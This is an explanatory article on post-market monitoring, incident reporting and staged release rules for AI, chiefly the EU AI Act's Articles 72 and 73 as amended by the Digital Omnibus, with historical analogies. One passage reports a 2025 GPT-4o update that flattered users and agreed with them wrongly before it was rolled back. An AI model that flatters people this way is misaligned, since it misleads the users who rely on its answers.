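# Post-market monitoring duties and mandated staged deployment in AI legislation

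## How slow rollouts gave time to find faults, and what law can put in their place

Post-market monitoring is the planned, continuing collection and analysis of data on how a product performs after it goes on sale. Staged deployment is the release of a product to successively larger groups, or for wider uses, with a decision before each expansion. Drug makers have been subject to rules on both for decades. In the 2020s the European Union and some US states began to write monitoring and reporting duties for artificial intelligence, and there are also proposals to stage the release of the most capable AI models. Both kinds of rule address the faults that tests before sale miss. An AI model can reach so many people so quickly that such a fault may affect most of them before anyone notices.

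### What slow sales did

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, modified them to address the causes it thought likely, and resumed flights in March. Two weeks later a second Comet broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people, and the British government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness.

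Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights until the metal tore. The cause was fatigue. Each flight stretched the pressurised cabin slightly, and cracks grew from the corners of openings in its skin. The two lost aircraft had made only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. De Havilland had tested for fatigue before selling the plane, but on a cabin section that it had earlier put under much higher pressure. The higher pressure had made the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the test section lasted longer than the cabins in service.

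Airlines were flying fewer than two dozen Comets at the time because the factory could not build them any faster, not because anyone had planned it as a safety measure. As a result, the fault came to light while few people were flying in jets. A redesigned Comet went into service in 1958, and nearly everyone who has flown in a jet airliner has flown in one whose designers knew about the problem.

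A slow rollout creates a time buffer, a period in which someone can find and correct a fault while few people are exposed to it. This matters most for faults that testing is bad at catching, such as rare ones. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has about a 90% chance of missing it. The first months of sales continue the test on early customers, who are exposed to faults that can be corrected before later customers buy the product.

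Well before AI, fast-selling consumer goods had shortened the time available to find faults before a product spread widely. Samsung put its Galaxy Note 7 phone on sale on 19 August 2016 and recalled it on 2 September, after 35 reports of faulty batteries. By then about 2.5 million phones had shipped. Some replacements caught fire too, and Samsung discontinued the model in October. Most owners returned their phones, and in December the company issued a software update in the United States that stopped the remaining ones from charging.

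Slow rollouts protected people only from faults that appeared before the product had spread widely. Asbestos takes decades to cause disease, and by the time doctors understood the danger, asbestos was already widely used in buildings.

### A new model arrives with its users already there

Most people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on computers the provider controls and answers requests over the internet. The provider doesn't have to build or ship anything for each customer, and the number of customers is now very large. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News. On 29 September, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's "collective" total at 1.2 billion a week. On 3 December, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* relayed Bloomberg's account of a company briefing, which gave ChatGPT more than 1.2 billion weekly users, more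 than 100 million of them paying. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported Alphabet's figures of 28 October 2026, which showed that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before.

These numbers are less precise than they look. A monthly count includes people who open an app only once in four weeks, so the Gemini and ChatGPT figures measure different things. In a study cited in Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges that it can count people with several accounts or devices more than once. Even if the figures were cut substantially, each service would still have hundreds of millions of people using it.

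The time available to find faults depends on how quickly each new model reaches users, not on how quickly the app grows. CTV News reported that OpenAI took almost four years from the launch of ChatGPT to reach a billion active users. That is fast growth, but it still leaves plenty of time to find faults. The model inside the app, however, changes far more often. When a provider makes a new model the default, that model reaches the app's existing users in the time a software update takes.

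Providers decide how many people get a new model on the first day, and at the moment they often hold back. Rijo notes that free Gemini accounts have had only Flash-Lite, the lightest of the app's models, since 9 October 2026. Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on 13 October, is open only to consumers on paid plans. Google gave the still stronger Gemini 4 Carbon first to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Counting all of the app's billion users as exposed to a new release therefore overstates its reach, probably by a lot. But a paid tier is no longer a small pilot group. OpenAI's now has more than 100 million people, about forty times the number of Note 7 phones that Samsung had to recall.

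The Gemini app's user figures also leave out people who use Google's models through other companies' software, such as a bank's help page, and who may not know they are using one. Those companies connect to the models through a programming interface, which by late October was handling nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute, more than four times as many as a year earlier.

### Hosted models and released weights

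A provider can correct a hosted model quickly as well as release it quickly, which is an advantage over an airliner or a phone. The provider holds the only working copy, or controls every place where one runs. It can change the model's instructions, filter its answers, switch off a feature or restore the previous version, and the correction reaches every user without their having to do anything.

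On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. The results of the company's automated tests and of a trial on a small share of users had looked fine. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday, complaints from the public had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took around 24 hours.

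Once somebody had decided on the correction, it took about as long as an aircraft mechanic needs for one aircraft. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, and many of them had the faulty version for several days. Restoring an old model also does not undo what people have already done on the faulty model's advice, or any action that model has already taken on a website or in a user's files.

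None of this applies once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's servers or permission. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, a cautious and staged release by the standards of the time. Within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it could not delete the copies on private machines. A developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch but cannot make them, which limits what any deployment rule can do about such models.

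### Duties before sale and duties after it

Product law divides a maker's duties into pre-market and post-market ones. Before the sale, the maker must assess risks, run tests, write the technical documentation and show that the product meets the requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, this last step is called conformity assessment, and the company carries it out alone or with an outside body, depending on the system. Once the product is on the market, the maker must monitor how it performs, report certain events to the authorities and correct any faults.

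Pre-market duties address the faults that a tester can think of and reproduce. De Havilland's fatigue test and OpenAI's trial on a small share of users were both sensible pre-market checks, but they missed the faults that mattered. Post-market duties address the remaining faults, but someone has to encounter a fault before anyone can report it, which pre-market duties try to prevent.

The Act distinguishes between withdrawing an AI system and recalling it. In the amended text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out with the changes marked, a "withdrawal" stops a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while a "recall" covers systems that customers already have. A recall can mean getting the systems back, taking them out of service or disabling them. The provider of a hosted model can both withdraw and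 recall it with one change on its own servers.

The line between before and after release is also less clear for AI than for a car. A car leaves the factory once, but a provider may change a hosted model every few weeks, and each change could introduce a fault that the original tests could not have found. For its strictest class of systems, the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a large enough change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment. Smaller changes go straight to users, so post-market monitoring has to catch any faults they introduce.

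### Two ways to replace the buffer

The harm a fault does before it is corrected depends on how long the correction takes and how many people are exposed in the meantime. If slow sales no longer give time to find faults, a legislature can try to restore that protection by speeding up correction or by limiting how many people are exposed before it.

One approach is to shorten the delay in correcting a fault. Someone has to notice the problem, connect it with the AI system, tell a person who can act, and get it corrected. A duty to monitor covers noticing the problem. A reporting clock, which is the time a law allows between a stated trigger and the report, covers telling someone. If the company is slow to correct the problem, an authority with the power to do so can order a correction or a recall. Laws of this type still let the company release its product to everybody on the first day.

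The other approach is to limit exposure while faults are still being found. A law could require a company to start with a small group and show some evidence before it moves to a larger one. Or it could set a deployment cap, a legal limit on the number of users, units, places or uses that a system may reach. These rules would slow rollouts by law, as slow manufacturing once did in practice. They wouldn't help people find faults sooner, and may even delay finding them, because fewer users produce fewer reports.

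Mandated staged deployment depends on post-market monitoring, because a decision to enlarge a release needs evidence from the stage before. But the two place different burdens on a company. A reporting duty takes staff time and causes some embarrassment, while a cap on the size of a release means losing customers.

### Who has the duties, and since when

When a hospital buys software to sort patients by urgency, the company that developed the software and sells it under its own name is the provider. The hospital, which uses the software in its own work, is the deployer. Hospital staff are likely to see a fault first, but only the provider can repair it, and much of monitoring law is about getting information from deployers to providers. Another company may also be involved if the software runs on its general-purpose model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks, like the models in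 ChatGPT and Gemini.

The US state laws place duties directly on the frontier developer, the company that trains a foundation model (roughly the American term for a general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Under these laws, who made the model matters much more than what the customer does with it.

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on the market and can order a correction, withdrawal or recall. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since July 2026 it has also been "exclusively competent" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the amended *Article 75*) for some AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports from frontier developers.

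Much of the EU's AI Act does not apply yet. It takes effect in steps, the last main one on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Obligations for high-risk AI systems, the class under the strictest product rules, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. This amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The obligations will now apply from December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act) and from August 2028 to those that belong to a regulated product such as a medical device (Annex I). Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the amendment also revised the requirements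 for post-market monitoring.

California moved faster with a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has its own law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Its definitions and its bans on certain AI practices start to apply |
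| 2 August 2025 | Its duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs the state's frontier AI law |
| 19 November 2025 | The European Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2026 | California's law takes effect |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
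| December 2027 | EU obligations begin for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| August 2028 | EU obligations begin for high-risk systems under Annex I |

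## How the EU AI Act makes providers monitor high-risk systems after sale

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. These systems include software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or forms part of a medical device. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.

### What the provider has to set up

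The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. A company whose software sorts CVs for shops can do less monitoring than one whose software advises on anaesthetic doses. The provider first decides how much monitoring is enough, though an authority may later disagree.

The monitoring must follow a written plan included in the technical documentation, the file in which a provider shows that its product meets the Act's requirements. That file must be ready before the first sale, so the provider has to decide by then what it will measure. For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, no outsider has to read the plan at that stage. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, those providers assess their own systems, and among Annex III systems only biometric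 ones may need assessment by an outside body.

After the sale, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. The data can come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems.

The provider then uses the data to check whether the system still meets its original requirements, including those on data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Under the Act's definitions, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, this monitoring is meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

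Companies with a similar monitoring duty under another law don't have to run two schemes. A maker of medical devices can add the AI Act's elements to its existing monitoring plan if the result protects people equally well. Banks and insurers have the same choice for systems that score credit or price certain insurance. Article 72 no longer covers machinery. The Digital Omnibus, reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved it to the EU's machinery regulation, where equivalent requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

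### From the deployer's logs to the provider's correction

Monitoring depends on records, so a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime. The logs have to help people spot risks, recognise substantial modifications and do the monitoring that the Act requires. The logging rule, on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* page, lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that checks a face on camera against a database. Those logs must cover the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, the provider works out which events to log.

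A provider that hosts the software probably already has most of the logs, but it may have none if a deployer, such as a hospital, runs the software on its own computers. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, sets a different period. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page has the rule for deployers.

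Neither the deployer's monitoring duty nor Article 72 requires a deployer to send its logs to the provider. Deployers must monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and inform the provider "where relevant", while Article 72 refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. A provider that wants monthly figures from its customers should therefore include that requirement in the contract.

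If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. If it identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately and then the authority. The provider also has a reporting deadline.

The threshold for corrective action is lower. According to the European Commission's *Article 20* page, a provider with reason to consider that its system no longer conforms to the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it and inform the authorities. Otherwise, the provider can find and correct the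 breach without any authority hearing of it.

Data from deployers may not reach the provider even when everyone obeys the law. The deployer may keep logs that nobody can find. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question or that someone knows how to retrieve the records. A bank that uses a high-risk system meets its monitoring duty by following the financial-services rules on internal governance, even if doing so produces no data the provider could use.

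The police have a wider exemption. Neither the provider's duty to collect data nor the deployer's duty to monitor and inform covers the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement authorities. The Act defines this as data on preventing, detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exemption keeps the files of live investigations away from software companies, but it can also keep them from learning about faults. Police forces use face-recognition systems, for which the Act requires the most detailed logs. If a force treats its false matches as sensitive, the company that could repair the software may never learn of them. Police forces must send annual reports on searches of recorded footage to the market surveillance and data-protection authorities, but these also leave out the sensitive data.

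Faults can also arise from interactions between systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from four vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model on newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. This slightly changes what the estimates mean, so the ward system may raise alarms less reliably even though nobody has modified it. The first vendor sees an improvement in its data, while the ward system's vendor may see a decline without knowing the cause, because the Act largely does not specify how companies along the chain should notify each other of changes.

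### A recruitment system that drifts

Suppose 40 employers use the same software to rank job applicants. When it went on sale, it wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, regardless of background. Over the next year, the mix of applicants changes, and the rate rises to 18% for one ethnic minority.

The log for each application might hold the time, the software version, the score and whether a recruiter overruled it. It cannot show that a rejection was wrong, because the employer never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. To estimate how often the system wrongly rejects applicants, someone has to reread a sample of rejected applications. The Act does not specifically require this, and a provider that left it out of its plan could collect a lot of performance data without measuring wrongful rejections.

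Even with such a review, one employer would struggle to see the problem. If it gets 50 qualified applicants from the minority each month, it would wrongly reject about five of them at the old rate and about nine at the new rate. But an unchanged system would wrongly reject nine or more in roughly one month in seventeen by chance, so a single bad month is weak evidence of a change. Across all 40 employers, expected wrongful rejections would rise from 200 a month to 360, far more than chance could explain, but only the provider is in a position to pool those figures.

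The provider may have trouble getting this data. Ethnic origin is among the special categories of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the Act has allowed both providers and deployers to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. An employer could therefore check its own results for bias but could not send the provider the records behind them. It could presumably send totals, since totals for a large enough group don't identify anyone, but someone would have to request them in a standard format.

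The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also poorly suited to catching slow drift. An employer that deletes its logs after six months will no longer have the early ones, which it needs as a baseline, by the time the rate reaches 18%. However, the Act also requires a retention period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which may well be longer for this kind of software.

Once an employer has reason to suspect discrimination, it must stop using the software and inform the provider and the authority, because discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights. The provider must correct the system once it has reason to consider that it no longer meets the Act's requirements. The Act sets no numerical threshold for either duty. A provider could reasonably attribute the difference to noise at 12% but not at 18%, and the Act leaves where to draw the line between them to judgement. A good monitoring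 plan would set a threshold beforehand, for example by requiring an investigation whenever one group's error rate rises three percentage points above its starting value.

### When an update needs a new assessment

The obvious correction is to retrain the model on recent applications. Retraining requires a new conformity assessment only if it is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses a slightly lower threshold, a change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A system that keeps learning on its own after sale doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

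The drift itself is not a modification, since nobody changed the system. CERRE examines several other changes to a recruitment system, but whether they count as modifications is not entirely clear.

| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The vendor or employer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications | Not if the first assessment planned for it; otherwise it depends on the effect, for example on different groups |
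| The employer lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the vendor's own settings | Unclear, although the risks may change |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |
| The employer adds video analysis and uses the system for internal promotions | Likely, unless the first assessment covered it |

In the last case, the employer becomes the provider of the modified system and must monitor it. The original vendor must then help, for instance by disclosing known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The Act does not appear to require the employer to tell the vendor about the change.

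How often a provider must repeat its assessment depends mostly on how broadly it described future updates in the first one, which CERRE calls a strategic choice. A broad description lets the provider make many updates without a new assessment. Vendors of recruitment software assess themselves, so a new assessment requires paperwork and time but not an outsider's approval.

CERRE recommends that routine updates generally stay outside the regime, so that companies don't put off improvements for fear of a new assessment. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which were among the CERRE members that supported or advised the series, would benefit from this approach, although the paper gives only its author's views. The argument still has some force, because a vendor that has just found discrimination in its product should not have a reason to delay the repair. Many small updates could also add up to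 a different product, so CERRE suggests that the AI Office could provide for a periodic review of whether the changes have together become substantial.

### The template that became guidance

The original Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of the elements every plan had to contain. After that date had passed, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to adopt the template. The Commission must now publish guidance, including an optional template, by 2 September 2027.

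The legislators explained in recital 41 of the Omnibus that they wanted binding common rules only where strictly necessary, and wanted providers to be free to fit monitoring to their own organisation. This is sensible to a point. A vendor of recruitment software needs error rates by group, while a company that controls pumps in a waterworks needs to know about sensor failures and near misses, so a single form for both could easily include many questions that don't apply. A binding form would also be slow to change once people learned which measurements were useful.

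However, uniform plans would have let an authority compare providers and notice if one did not break down any of its measurements by group. A list of compulsory elements would have mattered most for the systems that no outsider assesses before sale. Without such a list, a provider can write that it will "review customer feedback quarterly", and the authority has to argue that this is not active and systematic collection. Smaller companies may also have wanted a standard form so that they would know when they had done enough.

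The guidance could still recover much of this if it lists the measurements that authorities expect for each kind of system, since few providers will want to explain why they left them out. But the guidance is due only three months before the first high-risk obligations begin, and a provider that launches a product that December will need a finished plan.

### When the monitoring duty starts

The Omnibus made it hard to determine when Article 72 applies. The amended Article 113 postpones only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Those sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties on logs, correction and monitoring by deployers. Article 72 and the incident-reporting rule, Article 73, are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone,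 so they fall under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026.

Taken literally, the AI Act has required providers to monitor their high-risk systems since August, although the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply yet. Providers would also have to check those systems against requirements that are not yet in force.

Lawyers and official bodies mostly give start dates for the high-risk rules as a whole, not for each article. The Future of Privacy Forum gives no separate start date for Articles 72 and 73. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines use the later dates for Article 6, the classification rule. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, describes the Act as partly applicable and due to take full effect in 2028. If no system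 can legally be high-risk before Article 6 applies, Article 72 covers no systems until then.

The grace period for older systems also suggests that December 2027 is the practical start of Article 72's duties for Annex III systems, though the amendment does not specify this. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules (apart from its bans) apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the high-risk date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Every high-risk system on sale today was on the market before that date, so even if Article 72 is already in force, it would currently bind few providers, if any.

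According to recital 39 of the Omnibus, the grace period also covers later units of the same type and model if a single unit was lawfully sold before the date. A vendor that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies for years without monitoring any of them under Article 72. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private employers' systems have none.

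How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act treats the term as equivalent to a substantial modification. That test is awkward here because it compares a change with the system's first conformity assessment, and exempt systems never had one. AI products change often enough that many will probably lose the exemption within a year or two. But the rule also gives vendors a reason not to change an old design, even when it needs work.

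### Evidence from medical devices

No provider of a high-risk system has yet had to carry out an Article 72 monitoring plan, so the best evidence comes from medical devices, whose makers have had monitoring and reporting duties for much longer. Much of that evidence comes from the US, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes the reports it receives.

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) measured the time between a manufacturer learning of an event and the FDA receiving its report. The rules generally allow 30 days. The study covered about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% of them on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The remaining reports had missing or invalid dates.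 Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. These figures probably overstate how well the system works, because they leave out events that manufacturers never reported.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The recalls show that people find faults in AI products after sale, many of them early, but not how many faults go unnoticed.

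The drifting recruitment system has a closer parallel in medical devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and judged the reporting system inadequate for such products. The system works best for distinct events, such as a part breaking or a patient coming to harm. A model that slowly becomes less accurate because its patients have changed may never produce an event that a nurse would think to report.

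On paper, Article 72 is better suited to that kind of fault because it requires the provider to actively look for data. These three studies can't show whether providers will look hard enough, since none of them compared manufacturers that had a monitoring plan with manufacturers that had none.

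## How serious incidents with high-risk systems are reported and acted on in the EU

Monitoring under Article 72 of the AI Act should catch a slow decline in a system's performance that no nurse or recruiter would think to report. Article 73 covers faults that come to light because somebody gets hurt. It requires the provider to tell the authorities within days, and the authorities can then order a correction or a recall. Like the monitoring duty, this rule covers only high-risk systems and will in practice bind providers from December 2027 at the earliest. A general chatbot usually falls outside it, even if its advice contributes to a death, because whether a system is high-risk depends on the uses its provider intends.

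### What counts as a serious incident

In the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
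- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no thresholds for what counts as a serious incident. The European Commission's September 2025 *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives some, but a court could later disagree with them.

The threshold for harm to health is fairly low, and a broken arm would probably meet it. The Commission's list of qualifying harms, adapted from guidance on medical devices, includes a condition that puts someone in hospital or keeps them there longer, temporary impairment of a bodily function, and psychological illness bad enough to stop a person managing daily life.

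The threshold for infrastructure is much higher, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples include patient records that nobody can reconstruct, contaminated water or soil, and a substation that would take years to replace. If software blacks out a city for only a day, that probably doesn't count unless someone was harmed in the meantime.

Breaches of fundamental rights are the hardest reportable incidents to define. The Act does not require the breach to be serious, so read literally, it would make a provider report every violation of equality or data-protection law that its system led to. The European Commission proposes a much narrower reading that covers only infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Its examples of reportable infringements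 are recruitment software that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender, credit scoring that excludes people with names from a certain region, and face recognition that often misidentifies people from particular ethnic groups.

That is a fair worry, but the draft is inconsistent about scale. One of its examples of indirect harm is a single person who doesn't get a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. It is also unclear what the vendor should do about the recruitment software described earlier, which drifted from rejecting 10% of qualified applicants from one minority to rejecting 18%. The vendor would have to correct the software in any case, but it could argue that it had nothing to report because the software only rejects that minority more often and does not exclude them.

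The Commission suggests that property damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and that the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Cultural value and people's livelihoods also count. For environmental damage, the Commission borrows tests from existing EU law, such as how long the damage lasts and whether it is reversible.

The words "directly or indirectly" matter because many high-risk systems only advise a person, who then decides. The Commission asks whether the harm would have happened without the malfunction. If software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result and gives the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the harm. The same applies when recruitment software discards good candidates before any human sees their CVs. The Commission would exclude harm from unexpected user errors, but not harm from misuse that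 the provider could reasonably foresee. Providers will have an incentive to attribute incidents to user error, and the draft offers little help in telling the two apart.

In every case the harm must already have happened. Suppose software ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint, but an alert dispatcher sends an ambulance anyway. This is a near miss, an event that caused no reportable harm but could foreseeably have done so. Article 73 does not require anyone to report it. Under EU law on critical services, by contrast, operators must also report incidents that could have caused a significant disruption. Near misses probably happen far more often than deaths and can reveal the same faults, so the authorities miss many early warnings. The provider's monitoring plan should still detect near misses.

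### The trigger and the time limits

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one, and no later than 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that establishes the link on day three but waits until day fourteen to report has therefore broken the rule.

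If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it or the deployer suspects a link to the AI system, and no later than ten days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several countries. The breach can either affect people in at least two member states besides the one where it began or where the company is based, or be committed by the same operator in at least three member states at once. The European Commission adds that the breach must also be a serious incident in its own right. A vendor whose recruitment software shuts out an ethnic minority in Germany, Spain and Poland might therefore have two days to report, but would have fifteen if the fault occurred in only one country.

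An investigation can't be finished in two days, so the Act lets the provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The Commission expects this first report even if it isn't yet clear whether a disruption is irreversible.

Deployers have a shorter limit. They must inform the provider "immediately", which the Commission takes to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes on the provider's duties, including reporting the incident.

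### Investigating without spoiling the evidence

After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must also cooperate with the authority, which in the Commission's view means answering within 24 hours. The provider must tell the authority before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

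Evidence is harder to preserve in a hosted AI system, which may change every week, than in a crashed car, which stays in a garage. According to the European Commission, the alterations that matter include software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files. A routine update could therefore destroy the evidence before anyone at the company has heard of the incident.

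Article 73 allows a quick repair because the provider only has to inform the authority, not wait for permission. This applies even when the repair changes the component that caused the trouble, as it did when OpenAI restored the old version of GPT-4o in April 2025. A provider can send a short message, save a copy of the faulty version with its logs, and correct the fault the same afternoon. Saving a copy of software takes little effort, and the final guidance should explicitly call for it.

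### What a national authority can order

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take "appropriate measures" under Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. That regulation reserves withdrawal and recall for serious risks that no other measure can remove, so the authority must respond within seven days, but the problem need not be fixed by then. The authority must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, whether or not it has acted. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality commission. Those bodies can obtain documents through the authority and ask it to have the system tested.

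The main powers of correction are in Articles 79 to 82. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. Providers must give the authority full access to their documentation and their training and testing data. The authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other methods have failed. If the system runs on another company's general-purpose model and the authority can't get the information it needs about that model, the AI Office can obtain that information and has 30 days to pass on what it considers relevant.

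If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The correction must cover every copy the company has sold in the EU, not just in the country of the incident. If the company does too little, the authority itself provisionally bans, withdraws or recalls the system. Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If someone objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to settle the matter. Until then, the system may stay on sale elsewhere.

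The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, however, and the 15 working days begin only when the authority has reached a conclusion.

Article 82 covers a system that meets all the Act's requirements but is still dangerous. An example would be dispatch software that is as accurate as its provider declared, but whose few errors fall mostly on people having strokes. The authority must require the provider to remove the risk within a period it sets, even if the provider can show that the system passed its conformity assessment. This power is useful because AI is a young technology and the Act's requirements may turn out to be wrong.

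Incident reporting depends on an authority able to receive the report. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance by March 2026, seven months after the August 2025 deadline. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the others time to catch up.

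### When the report goes to the AI Office

Since July 2026, some reports have gone to the AI Office instead. The new Article 75(1a) requires this when the provider of a high-risk system, or another company in its group, also developed the general-purpose model inside the system. The same applies to high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) gives Facebook, YouTube and Google Search as examples of services whose AI features now come under the Office.

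If Google sold recruitment software built on Gemini, it would report incidents to the AI Office, but a start-up that built the same product on Gemini would report to a national authority because it did not make the model. Some systems stay with national authorities even when one company makes both the model and the software built on it. These include systems in regulated products such as lifts, systems that control critical infrastructure, and systems that the police or banks provide.

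The time limits are the same, but the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a system from a company with its EU base in Ireland harms someone in Poland, the Irish authority receives the report, and Article 75(1a) does not require anyone to send it to the Polish authority. The Polish authority may still hear from the deployer.

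The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and others besides. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and an explanation of how it works, order a company to keep its data, and bring in outside experts at the company's expense if it finds a breach. It can also accept a company's promises and make them binding. If it finds non-compliance, it must send the company its preliminary findings and then adopt a decision, in which it can order corrective measures and impose a fine.

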